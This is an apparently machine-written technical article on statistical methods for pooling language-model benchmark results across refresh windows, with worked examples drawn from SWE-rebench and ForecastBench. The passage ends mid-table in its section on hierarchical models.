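# Pooling evidence across refresh windows of a rolling benchmark: hierarchical models, time weighting and sequential updating

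## Rolling benchmarks and the precision of a single window

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions or tasks, called items, that a program can usually mark right or wrong. A model's score is the share of items it gets right. In a rolling benchmark, the maintainers add a batch of new items every few weeks or months, and they may retire old ones. The batch for one period is called a refresh window, or window.

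Maintainers refresh a rolling benchmark because public test items leak into training data. Developers train models on text and code from the internet, so once an item and its solution are online, a later model may have been trained on the answer. OpenAI's February 2026 post *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that gains on this widely used set of programming tasks increasingly reflected exposure during training, and gives this as the reason for dropping it. An item that first appears after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end, cannot have leaked to that model in this way.

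New items take work to make and check, so each window tends to be small and its score noisy. Pooling results from several windows is the natural remedy, but old results may describe easier items, leaked items or an earlier version of the model. Statisticians have dealt with versions of this problem in clinical trials that borrow data from earlier trials, in educational testing and in chess ratings. Applying their methods to rolling benchmarks of language models is not yet a settled practice.

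### How SWE-rebench refreshes its tasks

Researchers at the technology company Nebius maintain SWE-rebench, a benchmark that tests coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing and running code. Each task starts from a real problem report on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The agent receives the report and the project, and its fix counts if it passes the tests that came with the real fix. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) started from about 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, of which 294 made up the benchmark.

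Candidate tasks are plentiful, and the size of a window is limited mainly by the work of checking and running them. In the conference talk *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov (2026) described a monthly cycle in which the team collects problems from the previous month, verifies them by hand and runs about thirty models five times on each task. The SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard had 47 tasks in its November 2025 window and 57 in its February 2026 window. At the rate described in the talk, the February window would take about 8,500 agent runs.

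A refresh schedule has at least three settings: how often new items arrive, how many arrive, and whether old ones still count. SWE-rebench has changed the first two. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026), a news item, the team switched in May 2026 from small monthly updates to larger batches, beginning with 110 tasks for March, April and part of May. Old tasks stay available, and the collection had grown to 860 tasks by June 2026 (Andriushchenko, 2026, *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*). Visitors to the leaderboard can widen the date range to include earlier months, which is a crude form of pooling.

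A wider range of windows also turns more of the recent models red on the leaderboard, which marks any evaluation that includes tasks older than the model's release. The mark depends on both the model and the window, so the same February tasks can be clean for a model released in January and suspect for one released in April. Since release comes after the training cutoff, the rule also flags some tasks that the model cannot have trained on. The rule only compares dates, so it cannot prove that any particular evaluation is clean.

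### The standard error of one window

A small constructed data set makes the numbers concrete. One model takes six monthly windows of 50 items each.

| Window | Correct out of 50 | Score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 31 | 62% | 6.9 |
| 2 | 28 | 56% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 33 | 66% | 6.7 |
| 4 | 27 | 54% | 7.0 |
| 5 | 30 | 60% | 6.9 |
| 6 (latest) | 22 | 44% | 7.0 |
| All six | 171 of 300 | 57% | 2.9 |

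The standard error is the typical distance between an observed score and the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar items. To derive it, let X be 1 if the model gets a random item right and 0 if it does not, and let p be the chance of success. X has mean p. Because X² equals X when X is 0 or 1, the variance of X is p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent items add, so the number correct out of n items has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the square root gives

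$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In practice, the observed share replaces the unknown p in the standard error formula. For the latest window, the standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 50), or 7.0 points, and a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 30% to 58%. For all 300 items, the standard error is 2.9 points and the interval runs from 51% to 63%. The formula assumes that the items are roughly independent, but they need not be equally hard, since p is an average over the whole supply. SWE-rebench's 57 February tasks came from 46 repositories, so a few of them share a codebase and probably add slightly less information than independent tasks would.

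The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so six times as many items reduce it by a factor of only about 2.4. For a model that scores near 50%, a standard error of 2 points requires 625 items, or more than a year of windows at 50 items a month.

Published standard errors can conceal this. On the February 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% with a standard error of 0.66 points, while the formula above gives 6.3 points for the same score on 57 tasks. Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. An agent's path through a task is partly random, so SWE-rebench reports a standard error over five repeated runs. The published figure measures how much the score varies when the same model attempts the same tasks again. (Five runs that solved 36, 37, 37, 38 and 38 tasks would reproduce both published numbers.) The 6.3-point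 figure measures how much the score would vary with a different set of 57 tasks.

More runs do little to reduce the larger error, which comes from the choice of tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 34 of the 57 tasks in every run and 17 in none, so the result varied between runs on only six. Averaging over the five runs lowers the error from 6.3 points to about 6.0. When two models are tested on the same tasks, some of this error cancels in the difference between their scores, so a leaderboard can compare models more precisely than it can measure any one of them. The error doesn't cancel between windows, because the tasks are different.

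In the original paper, Badertdinov and colleagues compared results on tasks from January 2025 with results on tasks from March and April, and singled out GPT-4.1 as the only model that noticeably declined, from 31.1% to 26.7%. Based on their standard errors over runs (0.79 and 1.09 points), this fall of 4.4 points is more than three times the standard error of the difference. But those figures leave out the variation that comes from using different tasks in each period. The reported percentages are consistent with 117 tasks in the first period and 105 in the second. With samples of that size, the choice of tasks alone gives the difference a standard error of between 4.6 and 6.1 points, depending on how GPT-4.1's successes clustered by task, so the fall is less than one standard error. The other models mostly held steady on the same tasks, which is some evidence of a real decline, but the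 case is much weaker than the standard errors over runs suggest.

### What a pooled score could estimate

Whether 57% is a better answer than 44% depends on the question, and there are three plausible ones.

Someone choosing a model this month wants to know how well it does on items like those in the latest window. The latest-window score is an unbiased estimate of this (right on average over repeated samples), but it is noisy. Older windows help only to the extent that the model's true score then was close to its true score now.

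The average score over half a year is the mean of the six windows' true scores. Complete pooling, which treats all items as one sample with equal weight, estimates this mean without bias even if the scores changed a lot. With equal windows, the estimate is 57% and its standard error is 2.9 points, or 2.8 if the variance is computed window by window. Using only the latest window would discard five sixths of the relevant data.

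*Ability on a fixed scale of difficulty.* Someone tracking progress wants to know whether the model got better or worse, apart from any change in the items. Neither 44% nor 57% can show this, because the model may have weakened or the latest batch may have been harder, and one model's answers to entirely new items cannot separate the two. Separating them requires a link between windows, such as items that appear in both or other models that took both. ForecastBench, a rolling benchmark of forecasting questions, corrects for difficulty in roughly this way. Without such a link, more pooling gives a more precise average, but that average still mixes ability with difficulty.

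In the constructed data, the earlier five windows have 149 of 250 correct, or 59.6%. The latest window is 15.6 points lower, with a standard error of 7.7 points on the difference. A gap of two standard errors suggests a real drop but doesn't establish one. The gap hardly matters for estimating the period average. It is the main problem for estimating today's score, because the old windows may no longer be relevant. For estimating ability, it also raises a question about the items.

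### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics makes explicit how much the old results should count. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the model's true score θ before the new data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers given each possible θ. Multiplying the two and rescaling the product to total one gives the posterior, the updated distribution over θ.

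For right-or-wrong items the usual prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). If the model then gets k of n items right, the likelihood is proportional to θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k). The exponents add, and the posterior is another Beta distribution:

$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b)\;\rightarrow\;\text{Beta}(a+k,\;b+n-k), \qquad \text{mean}=\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

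So a and b behave like prior counts of right and wrong answers. The Beta(1, 1) prior is flat and treats every score from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Updating it with the latest window (22 right, 28 wrong) gives Beta(23, 29), which has a mean of 44.2% and a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Its 95% credible interval, the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, runs from about 31% to 58%.

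Now suppose we update on the five older windows first. Their 149 right and 101 wrong answers turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(150, 102), which becomes the prior for the latest window. Adding that window's 22 right and 28 wrong answers gives Beta(172, 130), with a mean of 57.0% and a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Entering all 300 answers at once gives the same result.

Using only the latest window and pooling completely are therefore the same calculation with different priors. The first uses a flat prior, which gives old answers no weight, and the second uses a prior that gives each old answer the same weight as a new one. A prior equivalent to fewer than 250 old answers would give them partial weight.

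*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of update to score language models, extends it to partial credit and allows earlier results to enter as a prior. With a flat prior, the method ranks models in the same order as plain averages do, so its benefit then is a better account of uncertainty, mainly for small samples. For a model with 50 right out of 50, the ordinary formula gives an absurd standard error of zero, while the flat prior gives a Beta(51, 1) posterior, with a mean of 98.1% and a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

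The method of Hariri and colleagues does not carry over to refresh windows unchanged. It gives every question its own success probability, estimated from repeated trials, and the uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the trials multiply. This uncertainty is correct for the average over a fixed list of questions, but like SWE-rebench's error over runs, it leaves out the choice of questions. Their prior also needs earlier results on the same questions. They suggest, among other uses, taking results from an older version of a model as the prior for a newer one, and demonstrate the possible gain on simulated models. In a rolling benchmark the questions are new, so no such results exist even when the model is the same.

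### Exchangeability

Borrowing information from old windows requires an assumption about how they relate to the new one. The standard assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the month labels would not change what the analyst expects before seeing the results. The true scores may still differ between windows, as long as the analyst has no reason to expect particular windows to score higher than others.

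Using the completely pooled average to estimate today's score requires a stronger assumption than exchangeability, because the true scores must be equal or very nearly so. Six windows can be exchangeable and still have true scores ranging from, say, 50% to 70%, in which case a 2.9-point error around the pooled average is a poor guide to any single month's score.

Exchangeability can also fail because of a documented change to the benchmark. In February 2026 SWE-rebench's maintainers removed the worked demonstrations from the agent's instructions, lifted a limit of 80 steps per task and began supplying, for some tasks, the names and signatures of functions that the tests call. Anyone who knew this had reason to expect February to differ from January before seeing any results. A weaker assumption may still hold, for example that the windows before the change are exchangeable among themselves.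 Time creates a more general problem, since neighbouring months are probably more alike than distant ones and old items have had longer to leak.

### Variance against bias

Choosing between the latest window and all six means trading variance, the scatter from having few items, against bias, the systematic error from including results that measure something else. A common way to combine them is the root mean squared error, the square root of the sum of the variance and the squared bias.

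Suppose the model's true score is 60% in the first five windows and 50% in the sixth. The latest-window score is an unbiased estimate of the current score, with a standard error of 7.1 points. Complete pooling has an expected value of 58.3%, which is 8.3 points too high. Its standard error is only 2.8 points, but the bias raises its total error to √(8.3² + 2.8²), or 8.8 points.

An average of the two groups can beat both extremes. Put weight w on the latest window and 1 − w on the five older ones. With variances v_new and v_old, and a true difference δ between the groups, the mean squared error for today's score is

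$$w^2 v_{new} + (1-w)^2\,(v_{old}+\delta^2)$$

Here v_new is 0.0050, v_old is 0.00096 and δ is 0.10, so the best w is about 0.69 and the resulting error is 5.9 points. The table gives errors in points for the same three estimates under two of the targets.

| Estimate | Error for today's score | Error for the six-window average |
|---|---|---|
| Latest window only | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| 69% latest, 31% older | 5.9 | 7.2 |
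| Complete pooling | 8.8 | 2.8 |

The ranking of the methods changes completely with the target. Complete pooling is the worst method for estimating today's score and by far the best for estimating the period average. The table has no column for ability on a fixed scale because the errors would depend on how much of the 10-point drop came from harder items.

The size of the change matters as much. If the true score had dropped only from 60% to 57%, complete pooling would estimate today's score with an error of 3.8 points, against 7.0 for the latest window alone. At some point between a 3-point and a 10-point drop, the latest window alone becomes more accurate, and a break-even rule can find that point. With real data, however, the drop δ has to be estimated. The estimate from the six constructed windows is 15.6 points, give or take 7.7, which is compatible with a drop small enough to favour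 complete pooling and with one large enough to make the old windows nearly useless for estimating today's score.

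## Separating harder items from weaker models

Sampling noise aside, the model's 16-point drop between windows 5 and 6 of the constructed data could come from lost ability or from harder items. If the expected score in a window is the model's ability minus the window's difficulty, raising both by 10 points leaves the expected score unchanged. Six windows give only six scores for estimating twelve unknowns, an ability and a difficulty for each window. Larger windows would measure those six scores more precisely but wouldn't separate ability from difficulty.

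Results from other models help because those models answered the same items. If a second model's score also fell by about 16 points, harder items are the likelier cause, since two unrelated models would rarely weaken by the same amount in the same month. If the second model's score stayed about the same, the first model has probably changed.

### The two-way model

The two-way model formalises this comparison by splitting each score into a part for the model and a part for the window:

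$$y_{mw} = a_m - d_w + e_{mw}$$

Here y is the score of model m in window w, a is the model's ability, d is the window's difficulty and e is noise. Ability has no window subscript, so each model is assumed to stay the same from one window to the next. This assumption lets us separate ability from difficulty. It is safe for a model with fixed, published weights and less safe for an online service whose developer can update it without notice. If every model did worse at once, say because the maintainers changed the instructions, the drop would appear in the two-way model as a harder window.

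Even with many models, the data determine only the differences between abilities and difficulties. Adding 10 points to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the scale with a constraint. The analyst can set the difficulty of a chosen window to zero, which makes a model's ability its expected score on that window, or set the average difficulty to zero. The choice shifts all the abilities by the same amount, so the gaps between models stay the same.

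A small constructed example adds two models to the original, model A, in windows 5 and 6 of the running data. Model C was not tested in window 6.

| Model | Window 5 | Window 6 | Raw average | Ability on window 5's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| B | 66% | 54% | 60% | 67% |
| C | 72% | absent | 72% | 72% |

The last column comes from least squares, which picks the abilities and difficulties that minimise the sum of squared errors. C has only one score, which determines C's ability but gives no information about how the windows differ. A fell by 16 points and B by 12, so the estimated difference in difficulty is their average, with window 6 harder by 14 points. Adding 14 points to the window 6 scores puts them on window 5's scale. A then has 60% and 58%, which average 59%, and B has 66% and 68%, which average 67%.

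C leads B by 12 points on raw averages and by 5 after the adjustment. More than half of the raw lead arose because C was not tested on the harder window. Rolling benchmarks routinely produce this distortion because new models arrive late and old ones drop out.

The example has five scores and four free quantities (three abilities and two difficulties, minus one for the constraint). The remaining piece of information is that A fell by 4 points more than B, which could mean that A weakened slightly on its own. With 50 items per window, the standard error of that difference is about 10 points, so it is not evidence of such a change, but even a moderate change would probably go undetected.

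This version gives each window its own free effect. Hierarchical models instead treat window effects as random draws from a common distribution, and other models let difficulty drift gradually.

### The Rasch model

Percentage points are a poor scale near the ends. By the estimate above, a model that scored 10% in window 5 should score −4% in window 6. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and long used in educational testing, avoids this by adding effects on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The chance that model m gets item i right is

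$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

where θ is ability and b is the difficulty of the item. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%.

The two-way estimate can be roughly compared with a logistic model that gives all items in a window the same difficulty. On the log-odds scale, A fell by 0.65 and B by 0.50, so window 6 was harder by about 0.57. A model that scored 10% in window 5 should then score about 6% in window 6, and C, which scored 72%, should score 59%. The two-way model predicted 58% for C, so the choice between the logistic and linear forms hardly matters in the middle of the scale. It matters a lot for a model that scored 95%, because the logistic form predicts 91% and the linear form 81%.

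In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) use a model that multiplies θ − b by a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply the probability of success on an item rises with ability. The Rasch model is the special case in which all items discriminate equally. They fitted their model to the results of 102 language models on six established benchmarks and found that many items with low discrimination were mislabelled. With the item parameters, they could score a new language model from a small selection of items.

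A rolling benchmark can't reuse item parameters in this way, because its newest items have no estimates yet. It has to estimate their parameters from the answers of the same models it ranks. With thirty models, as on SWE-rebench, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at best about 0.4 on the log-odds scale, and thirty answers are probably too few to estimate discrimination well. The data may not support anything more complex than the plain Rasch model or a single effect per window.

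### Paired differences

Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same window removes the window's difficulty without any need to estimate it:

$$y_{Aw}-y_{Bw} = a_A-a_B+(e_{Aw}-e_{Bw})$$

The subtraction also cancels some of the error from the choice of items, and how much depends on which items each model solved. The counts below are again constructed and are consistent with the scores above.

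| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window 5 | 25 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Window 6 | 18 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

On each item, the difference between A's and B's scores is 1, 0 or −1. The variance of this difference is the share of items that exactly one model solved, minus the square of the average difference. For window 6 that is 13/50 − 0.10², or 0.25. Dividing by 50 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 7.1 points for B's 10-point lead. If A and B had answered separate samples of 50 items, the standard error would have been 9.9 points. Averaging the two windows gives B a lead of 8 points with a standard error of 5.0.

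In the Rasch model the cancellation works item by item. Take an item of difficulty b that exactly one of the two models solved. The odds that A was the one are

$$\frac{P(\text{A right})\,P(\text{B wrong})}{P(\text{B right})\,P(\text{A wrong})}=\frac{e^{\theta_A-b}}{e^{\theta_B-b}}=e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}$$

and b has dropped out. We can therefore pool such items from any number of windows, however much the difficulty varied. Here A alone solved 9 and B alone solved 17, which puts B ahead by log(17/9), or 0.64, with a standard error of 0.41. That is about one and a half standard errors, much like the result in percentage points.

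Pooling differences between models is safer than pooling raw scores because it requires less to stay constant. Raw averages compare two models fairly only if both faced equally hard windows on average, while averaged differences require only that the gap between the models be stable. The gap can still change, for example when one model has trained on the older items, or when the mix of items shifts towards one model's strengths, as can happen with the prompts on Chatbot Arena (a site where visitors vote between two models' answers). Differences also don't show the absolute level, so someone who wants today's score still needs a separate estimate.

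### Chains of shared windows

Two models that never took the same window can still be compared through other models. Say a new model D took only window 6. C did not take that window, but A did, and A and C both took window 5. C's lead over D is therefore C's lead over A plus A's lead over D.

The two-way model can compare all the models only if lines drawn from each model to each window it took form one connected network. If A and B had both skipped window 6, the data would split into two separate groups, and adding 20 points to every ability and difficulty in one group would fit the scores equally well. Software may still print a single ranking, but the order of models from different groups then depends on the program's default constraint.

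A comparison becomes less precise with each link in the chain. The variances of the links add up, so if each paired difference has a standard error of 7.1 points, a chain of two links has a standard error of about 10 points and a chain of four has about 14. Using several models at each link reduces this error, but it doesn't help if those models all changed in the same direction, because that change carries into every later comparison.

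### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

ForecastBench depends on such chains. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, asks language models and people for the probabilities of future events and scores the answers as the outcomes become known. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, in which models received 1,000 questions every two weeks and human forecasters answered a subset of 200. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

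Plain Brier scores were comparable while everyone answered the same questions, but not once models began to come and go. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) introduced the present approach. Rounds still take place every two weeks and now have 500 questions each. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and conflict records, and half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A dataset question can ask for forecasts at up to eight horizons, from a week to ten years, so a single round produces results for years. The leaderboard updates every night as questions resolve, and the overall score weights the two halves equally.

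The difficulty-adjusted Brier score subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, γ, from the raw score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = (f-o)^2-\gamma_q$$

For dataset questions, γ comes from a two-way model with one effect per forecaster and one per question. For market questions, γ is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market price was 60%, a forecaster gave 70% and the event happened, the market's score is 0.16, the forecaster's is 0.09 and the adjusted score is −0.07. A negative adjusted score means that the forecaster beat the market. The preprint *Beyond Brier* points out that subtracting the same number from everyone cannot change the order of forecasters who answered the same questions, so the adjustment matters only when the question sets differ.

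The market rule models the market price as a forecaster that answers every question and whose ability never changes. Any two forecasters can then be compared through the price, even if they answered questions years apart. But if markets become more accurate over time, the rule will make later questions look easier than they are and underestimate the ability of later forecasters.

In *The Copier Line*, a detailed critique, Dominus (2026) found that the rule depends on the leaderboard. The tournament board, the source of most headlines, lets models use tools and other aids, and it uses market prices as described. The baseline board, for models without these aids, applies the two-way model to market questions as well. Over five days of published files, all 2,987 market-question difficulties changed on the baseline board and none changed on the tournament board. The institute told Dominus that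 the due-date price is a suitable reference for systems that can look things up, but not for models that can't. It also plans to retire the baseline board.

According to Dominus, rankings by the difficulty-adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking in the institute's simulations, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. In some of the simulations, market difficulty diverged from difficulty for forecasters, but they could only test the kinds of divergence their designers had thought of.

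Because few questions resolve quickly, a new model waits 50 days before it joins the main leaderboard. GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. A preliminary board lists submissions once 225 dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the human experts on that board in March 2026, but three had fallen back by mid-April. The order is still not settled after 50 days, and on market questions, according to Dominus, only about 70% of the top quarter stay there.

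### The missing overlap with human experts

ForecastBench's best-known comparison is between models and superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Thirty-nine superforecasters made forecasts for the benchmark once, on 21 July 2024. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the top-ranked model that October, scoring 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, and that their relative performance is "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

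This chain has a weakness on dataset questions, because a language model probably gets worse at forecasting current events as its training cutoff recedes, even though its weights stay the same. In the two-way model, some of that decline would appear as harder questions, which would make newer entrants look too good relative to the superforecasters. The institute limits this bias by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their cutoff, but some bias remains because the decline starts before then.

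On market questions, the market price provides the link. Human data are limited, though, because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. Those 57 count as much toward the overall score as the superforecasters' 521 resolved dataset forecasts.

### An index with a moving anchor

In March 2026 the institute replaced the Brier score on its leaderboard with a Brier Index that runs from 0 to 100%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as one minus the square root of the Brier score, so that always answering 50% gives an index of 50%. (They first claimed that the index, like the Brier score, always rewards honest probabilities, and withdrew the claim after readers objected. With hundreds of questions the distortion is tiny.)

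Adjusted scores can be negative, so the institute has to add back a constant, called the anchor, before taking the square root. For market questions, Dominus found that the anchor is the average difficulty of all questions in the pool. This average is the constraint that fixes the scale, and it changes as new questions resolve. The table shows market questions on the tournament board. The anchor for April and the adjusted score for that month's best AI system are calculated from the published indices.

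| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters, index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system, index | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, adjusted score | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Best AI system, adjusted score | +0.002 | −0.022 |

The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts and their adjusted score stayed the same. The anchor can't have caused the change in ranking, since it shifts everyone in the same direction on any given date. The adjusted scores show that the leading AI system in August did better than the leading one in April.

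Ratios of scores are also unreliable on such a scale. In April, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, said that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's anchor, the same two adjusted scores would make it 33% larger. The difference between the adjusted scores is the better number to quote because it is about 0.020 with either anchor.

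### The dispute over parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the difference, and submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. Earlier that month the superforecasters still ranked first overall with an index of 69.3, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, which had its own entry. Cassi's system had moved ahead of them on market questions.

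A large p-value can come from equal accuracy or from imprecise data, and here the data are imprecise. On Dominus's figures for market questions, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173. The published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference, more than twice the difference. The institute listed the overlapping intervals among its caveats and said the results fit parity better than outperformance. It also said the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

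Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that improving machines were being compared with a "frozen human baseline". It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts in teams. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection has merit, because a difficulty adjustment corrects for differences between questions and can't show how the same people would have done in teams or two years later. In April Good Judgment had also argued that AI developers now know the templates and sources of the dataset questions and can prepare for them. If they do, the two-way model will count any benefit from preparing as forecasting ability.

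Good Judgment's other main complaint was about models copying market prices. ForecastBench shows tournament entrants a market price from ten days before the deadline, and Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus used a paired comparison to measure how much the price helps. The institute runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price, so question difficulty cancels out. Over 30 such runs, the median gain from seeing the price was 15.7 index points.

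Copying market prices can't alone explain Cassi's place at the top, however. In August 2026, a forecaster who submitted the displayed price would have scored 70.9, and one who submitted the price on the due date would have scored 72.3, while Cassi scored 76.6. The superforecasters also saw the older, displayed price. But Dominus also found that 442 of the 527 entries with enough data did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries tested. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each did significantly better than the market when tested alone.

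Dominus also checked whether subtracting the market's error is a fair correction. When the market's squared error on a question was one unit higher, the average forecaster's was only about two thirds of a unit higher, so subtracting the full amount makes anyone who answered more of the hard questions look better than they should. This could have biased the comparison with the superforecasters, whose questions were all different from the AI systems', but their mix of questions was ordinary enough that correcting for it moved their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

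Direct comparisons avoid the chain. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions and compares the results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had won by 20 points. This supports the claim of near parity without any difficulty adjustment, although the professionals are different people from the superforecasters, as Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* stresses. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* went further and stated that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans on ForecastBench and similar tests, but the evidence that they beat top humans is considerably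 weaker than the evidence that they equal them.

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. If current AI systems answer the same questions, paired differences can replace the two-year chain. Good Judgment expects a one-off round to "merely reset the clock", and the new human scores would indeed start to age immediately. Repeating a smaller human round at regular intervals would keep the chain short.

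## Hierarchical models that partly pool the windows

The two-way model estimates each window's difficulty from that window's results alone. A hierarchical model also assumes that the windows' true scores come from a common distribution, so the older windows help estimate the latest one by showing how much windows usually differ. A score of 44% in the latest window is probably mostly bad luck if the older scores have barely differed, but it is more likely to be close to the true score if they have swung by 20 points from month to month.

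The estimate for each window lies between that window's own score and the average of all windows, which is why statisticians call the method partial pooling. How far the estimate moves toward the average depends on τ, the standard deviation of true scores between windows, excluding sampling noise. Six windows give only a poor estimate of τ, which causes most of the difficulties in this section.

### The two-level model

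Take one model and call its observed score in window w y_w and its true score there θ_w. The lower level of the hierarchy describes how items produce a score, and the upper level describes how windows differ:

$$y_w \mid \theta_w \sim \text{Normal}(\theta_w,\; s^2), \qquad \theta_w \sim \text{Normal}(\mu,\; \tau^2)$$

Here s is the standard error of one window, about 7 points for 50 items, and μ is the mean of the distribution that the windows come from. A Bayesian analysis also needs priors on μ and τ. The normal distribution approximates a count of right answers well when the score is near the middle of the scale, but less well towards 0 or 100%, where a logistic version of the model is better.

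The upper level treats the windows as exchangeable by giving them all the same μ and τ, regardless of date. Models for ordered windows drop this assumption. An analyst who knows of a break, such as SWE-rebench's change of instructions in February 2026, can give the windows before and after it separate means. The windows then only need to be exchangeable within each period, but the analyst has to estimate one more mean from the same six scores.

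Suppose for the moment that μ and τ are known. There are two sources of information about θ_w: the window's own score, with variance s², and the common distribution, with variance τ². Combining two normal sources means weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat\theta_w=\frac{y_w/s^2+\mu/\tau^2}{1/s^2+1/\tau^2}=B\,y_w+(1-B)\,\mu,\qquad B=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

The second form comes from multiplying the top and bottom by τ²s². B is the weight on the window's own score, and the estimate moves, or shrinks, a fraction 1 − B of the way from that score to μ. If τ is zero, B is zero and every window's estimate is the common mean, as in complete pooling, while if τ is very large, B approaches one and each estimate approaches the window's own score. Larger windows have a smaller s, so their estimates shrink less.

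### Shrinkage in the six windows

The method of moments gives a simple estimate of τ. Observed scores vary around μ with variance τ² + s², so subtracting the sampling variance s² from the observed variance gives an estimate of τ². The six scores have a mean of 57% and a sample variance of 0.00588. The sampling variance is 0.57 × 0.43 / 50, or 0.00490. The difference is 0.00098, and its square root gives an estimated τ of 3.1 percentage points.

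The weight B is then 0.00098/0.00588, or 0.17. The latest window moves from 44% to 54.8%, and the best window, the third, moves from 66% to 58.5%. The range across windows shrinks from 22 points in the raw scores to less than 4 in the estimates.

A low B doesn't mean that the latest window counts for only 17% of its own estimate, because its items also contribute a sixth of μ. Its total weight is about 30%, and each older window has about 14%. The same result can be written as a prior count. With a τ of 3.1 points, the common distribution is worth about 250 answers at a success rate of 57%, and adding 22 right and 28 wrong gives 54.8% again. (That the older windows also hold 250 items is a coincidence.)

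In return, the standard error for the latest window falls from 7.0 to 3.9 points, about what 160 current items would give on their own. This gain depends on the latest window being an ordinary draw from the same distribution as the others, and on 3.1 points being about the right value of τ. If the model really did get much worse, shrinkage removes most of the drop from the estimate.

### Which quantity the posterior describes

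A hierarchical model produces several posteriors that are easy to confuse. The table uses τ = 3.1 points and a flat prior on μ.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average true score of these six windows | 57.0% | 2.9 |
| Mean μ of the distribution behind the windows | 57.0% | 3.1 |
| True score in the latest window | 54.8% | 3.9 |
| True score in a window not yet seen | 57.0% | 4.4 |
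| Observed score on 50 items from that window | 57.0% | 8.3 |

The average of the six windows has the same error as under complete pooling. The error of μ is slightly larger because μ is the mean of an unlimited population of similar windows, of which these six are a sample.

The variance for a new window is τ² plus the variance of μ, because the window will differ from μ and μ is itself uncertain. The last row adds the noise from 50 new items, so it is the right one for judging next month's result. Next month's score could easily be 45% or 70% without any change in the model. Comparing it with the interval for μ, roughly 51% to 63%, would cause far too many false alarms.

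### The floor under the error of μ

Bigger windows help with some of these quantities more than with others. Each observed score varies around μ with variance τ² + s². The mean of K independent windows of n items each therefore has variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{p(1-p)}{Kn}$$

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first stays the same, so the variance of μ cannot fall below τ²/K no matter how many items each window holds. With six windows and a τ of 3.1 points, the smallest possible standard error is 1.3 points.

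| Windows × items | Total items | Standard error of μ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 50 | 300 | 3.1 |
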